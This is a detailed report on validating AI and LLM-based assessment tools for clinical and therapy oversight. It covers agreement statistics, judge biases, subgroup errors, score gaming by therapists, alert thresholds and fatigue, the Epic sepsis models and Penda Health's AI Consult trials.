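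Other studies report correlations in a similar range. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between LLM scores and those of trained human raters across the qualities it measured in therapy transcripts. *Automating the assessment of multicultural orientation through machine learning* reports an average of 0.75 on 613 responses from 100 participants. Multicultural orientation includes humility about a client's culture and willingness to take up openings to discuss it. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes work by Kumar (2025) in which three LLMs judged empathy in written conversations almost as well as experts and much better than lay people. The comparison with lay people is useful for a service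 that would otherwise give the job to untrained staff. But written conversations lack the tone of voice and silences of a therapy session.

Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) conducted the study closest to the psychotherapy service's concern about missed risk assessments. A coding team labelled all 193,257 statements in 476 crisis counselling calls for elements of suicide-risk assessment, and the researchers trained a model on some of the calls and tested it on others. For detecting any risk assessment, the model's agreement with human raters was 98% of the raters' agreement with each other. This figure compares two levels of agreement and is not the model's accuracy. For example, if the human raters had agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, the model would have agreed with them at about 0.69.

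For specific elements of the assessment, Imel and colleagues report F1, an average (the harmonic mean) of sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 was 0.86 for whole calls but 0.66 for single statements, and it often varied because some elements were rare. Calls in the study contained about 400 statements on average, and detecting that a topic came up somewhere in a call is easier than identifying the exact sentence. The lower figure matters to a supervisor who wants to use a flag to find the right moment in a recording.

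An F1 for detecting assessments can also be a poor guide to how well a model detects missing ones, which is what oversight needs. Suppose 90 of 100 calls contain an assessment. A model that labelled all 100 as containing one would have an F1 of about 0.95 but miss every call in which the counsellor failed to ask. The service should request sensitivity and positive predictive value for missing assessments. It should also note that four of the authors held shares in a company that three of them had co-founded. The study was careful and shouldn't be dismissed for this, but the shareholdings are a reason to want an independent replication. As da Silva and colleagues point out, the study tested whether an assessment took place, so its results don't extend to the assessment's quality.

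### Language models as judges of clinical text

Imel and colleagues trained a model on thousands of labelled statements, but newer tools such as shamiriAI often use a general-purpose LLM with a rubric in its instructions, an approach researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared the LLM with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task. Most of this work concerns text that another AI system wrote, such as answers to patients or draft notes, so it is only indirect evidence of how well an LLM can assess a therapist.

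Reported agreement between LLMs and human raters varies widely, even within medicine. *CQA-Eval* cites one study in which experts agreed with an LLM on the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an LLM and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. That is raw agreement, and if, say, 95% of the items had deserved a pass, an LLM that passed everything would have done about as well. All the responses came from a single model, and the paper warns against extending the result to other models.

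LLM judges can agree closely with experts on one category and miss another entirely. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used a panel of three LLMs to judge whether chatbots gave in to simulated emergency patients. Two clinicians rated 95 of the same conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel on this point, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. They also found 5 and 10 conversations, respectively, in which the chatbot had avoided the issue, but the panel found none. The main result does not show that the panel never used this category. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study by Williams and colleagues, where the best of five LLMs reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several LLMs into a jury helped little. It recommends validating each criterion separately, which is sound advice for therapy rubrics too.

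Errors can also run mostly in one direction. In a 120-item set from *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, physicians considered about 8 answers unsafe, while the LLM flagged about 53. It caught all 8, but its positive predictive value was only 15%. Such a tool might serve as a first screen if physicians have time to review the false alarms, but it would overstate the rate of unsafe answers by a factor of more than six.

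DeLucia and colleagues report even less encouraging results. They tested how well three LLMs could find incomplete answers to patients' questions, using a simple scale, a more detailed rubric and a checklist. The AUC, which is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90–92% of all the answers. Even when an LLM and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noted that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the LLM flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

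The newest of the three LLMs, GPT-5 Mini, dates from August 2025, and later models may do better. One of the two datasets also had no clinician scores for whole answers, so the researchers had another LLM, GPT-4.1, apply the clinicians' criteria. When they tested the checklist against this reference, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They excluded this result as circular because it largely measured agreement between two LLMs on the same list. A vendor might not exclude such a result, so the service should ask who produced the reference standard and reject any comparison in which an LLM produced it unaided.

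A supervisor who agrees with a tool's low score for a session may pass on the tool's explanation without noticing that her own would have been different. The therapist then works on the wrong thing. During validation, experts should write down their reasons before seeing the tool's, and the service should compare the two.

#### Length, fluency and the wording of the prompt

Li and colleagues describe several known biases in LLM judges, which may prefer longer responses, overvalue fluent text with weak reasoning, favour whichever of two answers comes first, or rate the output of related models too highly. Evaluators can reduce some of these biases by shuffling the order of answers, hiding their source, controlling length and repeating the judgement. A service can test for the first two with fairly little effort. It can pad fifty session notes of known quality with fluent sentences that add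 no clinical content, then score both versions. If the padded notes score higher, the score partly measures length.

Prompt wording also affects the results. DeLucia and colleagues gave one model, Llama 3.3, ten worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions. On one dataset, the share of incomplete answers that it caught rose from 27% to 68%, but the AUC hardly moved, from 0.65 to 0.64. The new prompt made the model more likely to flag answers but no better at telling good ones from bad. Rewriting a prompt could therefore double the number of flags without any change in the therapists' work. The service should record the exact prompt and model version that it tested, and treat the tool as new if either changes.

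An LLM would be more useful if it could decline to score a session it has no good basis for judging, such as one with a garbled recording. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) says it remains unclear whether automated judges can do this. The service can test for it by including some damaged transcripts and checking whether the tool still returns confident scores.

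Human ratings are still necessary when researchers use LLMs to evaluate a whole programme. In a study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, ratings by LLMs showed a larger effect than ratings by physicians. A second LLM is only a partial check, since two models can make the same errors.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

A good overall figure can hide poor performance for some patients. Suppose the test contains 200 sessions with a serious lapse, 180 in the service's main language and 20 in another. If the tool catches 162 of the main-language sessions (90%) and 10 of the others (50%), its overall sensitivity is still 86%.

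There are good reasons to expect such gaps. Da Silva and colleagues cite a comparison in which LLMs gave different psychiatric recommendations for patients of different races whose cases were otherwise comparable. *Same Illness, Different Voice* reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own words. In the same paper, the kappa between two LLMs was 0.70 across all styles of retelling but only 0.50 to 0.58 within each style. The pooled figure was higher because both LLMs could tell that some styles contained more additions than others. A tool for therapy sessions could likewise agree well with experts overall if it learned only that trainees score lower than senior staff, but it would be much less useful for telling one trainee's good session from her bad one.

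The service should break the errors down by patient group and again by practitioner group, because missed lapses mostly hurt patients, while false flags harm therapists. Language, accent, use of an interpreter, type of therapy and length of experience are sensible categories, as are ethnicity and gender where the service can lawfully hold the data. Estimates for small groups will be uncertain. If the tool catches 10 of 20 lapses, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The service should then either collect more cases from that group or keep full human review for it until there are enough.

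A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups will not always look equally accurate to the people affected, because positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) falls with the base rate. If lapses are common among new therapists and rare among experienced ones, most flags on the experienced therapists may be wrong. The service can't equalise both the error rates and the share of correct flags while the base rates differ.

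The experts may share the tool's bias. If none of them speaks Sheng, they and the tool may both mark down a provider whose joke in Sheng put a frightened student at ease, and the analysis will show excellent agreement. The panel needs some members who know the languages and communities in the recordings.

### Learning to satisfy the score

A validation study usually examines sessions by therapists who didn't know about the score. Therapists who do know may change their behaviour in ways that raise the score without helping anyone. If the tool checks for a question about suicide, a therapist can ask it in the last minute of every session, in the same words each week. If it counts reflections, she can repeat the end of each sentence back to the patient. If an LLM judge favours long and fluent text, she can have an LLM write up her notes, and her score may rise further if the two LLMs are related.

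Even without intending to cheat, a trainee who wants to improve will naturally do more of whatever the feedback praises. Da Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Tanana and colleagues in which 151 people who weren't therapists practised with a simulated client. The proportion of reflections was 91% higher among those who received feedback than in the comparison group, and still 76% higher after the feedback stopped. Counsellors value reflections, and the effect was large and lasting, but an automated classifier did the counting, and a count doesn't show whether the reflections were well judged. Another study, by Young and colleagues, found greater improvement in therapy skills among trainees who had AI feedback, but AI also scored the skills. Da Silva and colleagues warn that when one system both trains and scores people, some of the improvement may consist of learning its scoring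 criteria.

A service can detect gaming by having blinded experts rate a batch of sessions before launch and another some months later. If the tool's average score has risen from 4.2 to 5.1 and the experts' has stayed at 4.3, therapists have learned to raise the tool's score without improving their work. The experts should also use a measure that the tool doesn't report, since they too may come to reward familiar phrases. Keeping the criteria secret would make gaming harder, but a therapist can't contest a score if she doesn't know its basis. Lower stakes are a better defence, because a therapist has little reason to game a score that she discusses with her supervisor once a week, and much more reason if it decides her pay.

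### From agreement to better care

A tool can pass all these tests and still make no difference to patients. Feedback improves care only if the therapist reads it, accepts it and changes what she does, and if that change helps the patient. Validation tests none of these steps. It also doesn't show how supervisors will behave when they see the scores, because they didn't see any during the test.

The value of good human supervision is itself uncertain. Da Silva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only a small, statistically non-significant effect of clinical supervision on patients' symptoms. Even if a tool matched supervisors perfectly, its benefit to patients would be just as uncertain. One university clinic reported that its clients' depression and anxiety fell while it used AI-supported supervision, but those clients were also receiving therapy from supervised counsellors, so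 the AI's contribution is unknown.

Developers can strengthen the case for a tool by comparing its scores with something other than expert opinion. Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, built an LLM scale of patient engagement from 1,131 recorded sessions with 155 patients and checked it against measures from outside the transcripts. The links between scores and such measures may be modest. In another study in the review, a model that used the language of one session to predict the client's symptom rating at the next explained 7% of the variation. A link of that size may interest researchers but would be a poor basis for judging one therapist on one session. To learn whether feedback changes care, a service would have to compare the patients of therapists who receive it with those of similar therapists who don't.

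A test result also goes out of date as vendors update their models, therapists change their habits and new groups of patients arrive. The service can hold back its expert-rated sessions and test each new version on them, which takes little work once the ratings exist. But if staff keep adjusting the prompt until the tool rates those sessions correctly, the sessions no longer count as unseen, and the experts will have to rate new ones.

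## Setting alert thresholds that reviewers can keep up with

After a tool passes validation, someone still has to choose the threshold, the score at which it raises a flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, but it also produces more flags, and each one takes a reviewer's time. A service that lowers the threshold without adding review hours may catch fewer errors.

### Ten thousand encounters a month

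Suppose a service has 10,000 encounters a month, and 200 of them contain a serious error. The service can set its tool's alert threshold low or high, and its reviewers have 30 hours a month to check what it flags.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Flags | 1,160 | 336 |
| True flags | 180 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 41.7% |
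| Errors the tool misses | 20 | 60 |
| Review time needed, at five minutes a flag | 97 hours | 28 hours |
| Share of true flags that reviewers recognise (assumed) | 50% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 112 |

Either threshold is far better than no tool, since reviewers who read 200 encounters at random would find only about 4 errors. The tool misses 20 errors at the low threshold and 60 at the high one, but reviewers who tried to get through all 1,160 flags from the low threshold in 30 hours would have about a minute and a half for each. If hurried reviewers recognise half of the true flags and unhurried ones recognise 80%, the service catches 90 errors with the low threshold and 112 with the high one.

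If the reviewers instead spent five minutes on each flag, they would read 360 of the 1,160. Taken in no particular order, about 56 of those would be true, and the reviewers would recognise about 45. The comparison depends on the assumption that hurried reviewers recognise 50% of true flags. The low threshold would be better if they recognised more than 62%, so a service should measure that rate on its own staff.

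The general expression is:

errors caught = errors present × sensitivity × reviewers' detection rate

The detection rate is the share of true flags that reviewers recognise as errors. It falls as load rises, where load is the review time the flags need divided by the time available. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and load, so reviewers catch more errors only if sensitivity grows by a larger proportion than the detection rate shrinks. Here sensitivity grows by 29%, from 0.7 to 0.9, but the detection rate shrinks by 37.5%, so reviewers catch fewer errors.

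Review workload also limits how many encounters the service can monitor. In this example, each lost percentage point of specificity adds 98 flags. Thirty hours of review can support about 10,700 encounters a month with the high threshold but only about 3,100 with the low one, even if the software could process more. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' time. The paper argues that oversight becomes nominal if an organisation keeps exceeding this limit.

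Reviewers can fall behind in busy weeks even when the monthly total is within their capacity. In one fraud dataset that *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examines, reviewers would have had to look at 46% of events on average, but more than 50% in about 41% of the test periods. A team able to review half of the events would have had enough capacity for the average workload but too little in those periods.

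Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how much spare capacity a service needs. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a formula to people checking AI drafts in which the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. With the high threshold, the 28 hours of work fit into the 30 available, but u is 0.93 and the factor is 14. Five more hours would lower the factor to 4, cutting the average wait by more than two-thirds. The model also implies that when the queue is congested, reviewers will rationally check only the riskier drafts, and check even those less deeply. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it shows that the detection rate can fall even if nobody is tired or careless.

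### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to fewer alerts, or respond less carefully, as alerts become more frequent or less useful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.6 million reminders and drug alerts. The median clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per encounter, and by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

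The number of patients or encounters made no measurable difference, and clinicians did not respond less to new reminders as the months passed. This suggests that the number and repetitiveness of flags matter more than the reviewer's overall workload. If so, removing repeats is a good first step. But the study was observational, and accepting a reminder is different from recognising an error, so its percentages can't be used as the detection rate in the expression above.

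Prescribers dismiss warnings about drug interactions even more often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers in a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors in another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

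Most of these overrides may well have been correct. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A prescriber who has correctly dismissed ten alerts may dismiss the eleventh in the same way. Alerts that take more account of the patient seem to do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that prescribers accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts based on how patients' genes affect the way they break down the drug. The settings differ too much for a close comparison with the other two hospitals.

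Reviewers also miss more problems when problems are rare, even if they have enough time. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half when only 10% were.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* found a similar pattern among radiologists reading the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists who saw these images during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, detected 64% of the cancers with a specificity of 96%. Those who read them as a single set in the study detected 84%, but their specificity was 67%. The study readers were probably more willing to call an image suspicious, rather than better at distinguishing cancer. If people reviewing clinical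 records behave similarly, a positive predictive value of 15.5% would lower their detection rate even if they had unlimited time.

### A sepsis model and its successor

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%.

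Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap largely to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the clinician's intervention, so the model could be credited with predicting sepsis that a clinician had already recognised. About 12% of the patients it flagged in Michigan had sepsis. Changing the alert threshold could not have solved this, because lowering it would have produced more false alerts and raising it would have missed more cases.

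Those figures no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

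The better model still produces many false alerts. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different workload. These results may also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because clinicians were already seeing the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

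The number of false alerts also depends on what an evaluator counts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations while hiding its scores from clinicians. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, but 24 for every true one when they assessed the predictions hour by hour and looked for sepsis within the next eight hours. The second ratio is closer to what a nurse experiences, and a buyer should ask for it whenever a tool scores the same case repeatedly.

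Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later alert closer to the onset of sepsis. A service that mutes repeats could allow a new alert if the score rises sharply, but it would need to test that rule too.

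### From the cost of a miss to a threshold

Suppose a case has probability p of containing an error, a missed error does harm M, and a false flag does harm F. The expected harm is p × M if the case isn't flagged and (1 − p) × F if it is. Flagging is worthwhile when the first is larger, which means when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives an example that starts from the threshold instead. A man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

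The same reasoning gives a way to compare thresholds, called net benefit. Without the usual division by the number of cases, it is:

net benefit = true flags − false flags × F / M

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the low threshold in the 10,000-encounter example has a net benefit of 82 and the high threshold 120. If a miss is thirty times as bad, the net benefits are 147 and 133, so the low threshold is better. The two thresholds have equal net benefit when a miss is about twenty times as bad, because moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 784 false flags and 40 true ones, a ratio of about twenty to one.

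It is often easier to ask staff whether catching another error is worth the extra flags than to ask them to put a value on a missed error. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports that adding one criterion to the alerts on a 24-bed ward would detect one more event every ten days but add about 14 alarms, 13 of them false. A ward team can discuss whether the extra detection justifies the extra alarms.

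All of this assumes that reviewers handle each flag equally well, however many there are. With only 30 hours, the low threshold caught fewer errors and created more false flags, so it was worse however serious a missed error was. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give formulas for the net benefit that remains when capacity is limited, as when an intensive care unit has only three free beds. They show that the limit can change which strategy is best, and that a hospital can do the calculation before the model affects anyone's care.

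A simpler approach starts with the number of alerts that staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes agreeing this alert budget with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a tool scores 20 intensive care patients six times a day. If the team will accept two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be useful, the tool can raise an alert on at most 1.7% of the 120 daily scores and needs a positive predictive value of at least 33%. If no threshold meets both conditions, the unit needs a better tool or more staff.

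*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an emergency-department project that chose its threshold partly based on the expected number of alerts per shift. Simple rules, such as whether the patient had received the overdose antidote naloxone before arrival, served as a backup for patients below the threshold.

Setting an alert budget can be a staffing decision, even if it isn't presented as one. If a miss is thirty times as bad as a false flag, the low threshold does less total harm, but 30 hours of review are enough only for the high one. Managers who keep to 30 hours therefore accept 40 more errors a month that the tool never flags.

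### Tiers and ranking

In a tiered alert system, different flags require different responses, as with the red, yellow and green alerts at Penda Health. If both thresholds in the example are cut-offs on the same score, 336 flags lie above the high threshold and another 824 lie between the two. The 336 flags contain 140 errors, so reviewing them takes 12 minutes per error they contain. The other 824 contain only 40 errors, which raises the review time to about 103 minutes per error. It makes sense to review every flag in the upper tier and avoid interrupting people with the lower tier, which could instead be noted for the next supervision meeting.

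A tier can also reflect severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* notes that staff can miss critical alerts when alerts are too frequent or irrelevant. A separate tier for the most serious problems could keep those visible. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* concludes that studies have only shown tiering to be feasible at single sites.

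Ranking cases removes the need for a fixed threshold, because reviewers can start at the top of the list and stop when their time runs out. The list should be sorted by expected harm, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its severity. Suppose a service gives a missing care plan a severity of 1 and a missed suicide-risk assessment a severity of 20. A session with a 10% chance of a missed assessment then scores 2.0 and ranks above one with a 60% chance of a missing plan, which scores 0.6. Sorting by probability alone would reverse that order.

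*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) gives a practical reason to prefer ranking to thresholds. The reviewers it describes had been using threshold-based alerts, which they had no standard way to compare across millions of data streams. On a day with few alerts, they couldn't tell whether there were few public health problems or the system was badly calibrated, and they became less willing to keep looking.

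If every month brings more high-ranked cases than the reviewers can read, nobody will ever open the cases in the lower half of a ranked list. The service should record the score at which reviewers stopped each month, because that was the month's actual threshold. Someone also has to choose the severity weights, and a supervisor should be able to see and dispute them. The tool should send an immediate alert for an emergency, wherever it ranks, because waiting for a reviewer to reach it is unsafe.

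### Signs that a threshold is wrong

A change in the number of flags without a matching change in caseload is often the earliest sign that a threshold needs review. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts from the original sepsis model rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained about how many there were. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but they still took up staff attention when hospitals had little to spare.

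Signs that a threshold is too low include a growing backlog, a backlog that stays flat only because reviewers are spending less time on each flag, and staff finding ways to avoid the alerts. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting and described staff deliberately disabling alarms. A high override rate is harder to interpret because it can also result from fatigue. If a second reviewer agrees with nearly all the overrides, the service should probably raise the threshold. Frequent disagreement makes fatigue the more likely explanation.

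A threshold can also produce too few alerts, a problem that complaints about excessive alerts would not reveal. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes an early-warning system with a probability threshold of 0.72, although only about 4.4% of the time windows preceded a deterioration. Scores passed the threshold in 621 of 160,748 windows and caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded a deterioration.

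Staff complaints about alerts are an unreliable guide to whether the threshold is right. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that staff felt no fatigue because they didn't rely on the alerts. A more direct sign that the threshold is too high is a patient's complaint that reveals a serious error the tool didn't flag. The service also has to review a random sample of unflagged cases to find out how common such misses are.

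Sometimes a rule is faulty, and moving the threshold won't help. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of severe alerts, one pairing of two types of blood thinner produced almost half of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal thoughts that responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list, not to the reason for the current admission. Before changing a threshold, the service should sort a month of flags by cause and check whether one or two rules account for most of the false ones.

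## Giving AI feedback to clinicians

An AI tool can warn a clinician while the patient is still in the room, or it can send comments after the visit. Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, uses AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes as they type and warns them during the visit. Researchers have studied it in tens of thousands of patient visits and in a randomised trial. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship but often has no senior colleague to consult.

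### How AI Consult works

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with her stethoscope and heard signs of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

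*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software produces such an alert. It runs whenever the clinician types in the chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications field of the patient's record and then leaves that field. The software sends everything typed so far to OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o, with a prompt that describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of when to use each colour. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider.

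| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing; she can choose to open it |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing her plan. Her click shows that she closed the box, but not that she read the advice or agreed with it. If she changes the record, the LLM checks it again and may return a different colour. It receives only what she types, so it can't account for a child being limp or wheezing unless she records it.

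Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Running the check after each field solved this but caused new problems. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of a half-finished note, which produced another red alert. Clinicians also paused after each field in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rework it to bring the average response time below three seconds.

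An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button and chose what she wanted feedback on. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, who put the figure at about half, told Time that they didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need help. OpenAI adds that having to ask interrupted the visit. A tool that gives advice only on request will also miss errors the clinician doesn't suspect. Njeri thought the boy had a cold, so she would have had little reason to click.

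The two reviews of the early version's safety had conflicting results. Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). If that were the true rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably counted different things as harm.

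The same panel judged that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of records. Most of the harmful recommendations must therefore have come in records where the guidance as a whole matched the guidelines, so agreement with guidelines is a weak measure of safety. Clinicians were free to reject any of the advice and left 62% of the notes unchanged, but they didn't reliably reject the harmful recommendations, 67 of which reached the final notes. However, in 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes had disappeared from the final version.

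### The 2025 study

Penda gave the background version to half of its clinicians on 30 January 2025, choosing them at random within 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits up to 18 April, although the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

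In the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The tool prevented an estimated one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, these figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, down from 35%, and treatment errors in about 49%, down from 57%.

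That standard was not very consistent. When two physicians rated the same visit, the kappa for their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29. Such inconsistency usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it probably doesn't explain the result. The study's independence is a bigger concern. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

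Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also graded the notes. Their grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% for GPT-4.1 and 19.1% for o3) than the physicians' grades did (12.7%). The gap was smaller for diagnostic errors. Korom and colleagues raise the possibility that the models might favour notes from clinicians with the tool, because those clinicians had been revising their notes in response to a model from the same family.

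Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. Among those who had it, the share of visits in which the LLM's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%. The share stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group, whose notes the software checked without showing anyone the result. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were avoiding common mistakes before the tool could point them out. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if clinicians had learned to write notes that the LLM would rate better. Their notes did grow longer, to about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 in the other group. Independent physicians could help separate the two explanations by observing some visits with the tool switched off, which would also show whether clinicians had lost any skill by relying on it.

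The study measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign to encourage its use. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group would have. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to encourage use, coached clinicians individually, and sent each clinician their rate of unresolved red alerts and how it ranked against peers. It had also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the first month, a difference that could easily be chance, and 13% lower afterwards. A clinic that installed the software without the campaign might see a result closer to the first month's.

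Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

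Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided, without knowing who had used the tool, whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and a missed diagnosis or other safety event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. These counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the value for no difference, the trial did not establish a benefit.

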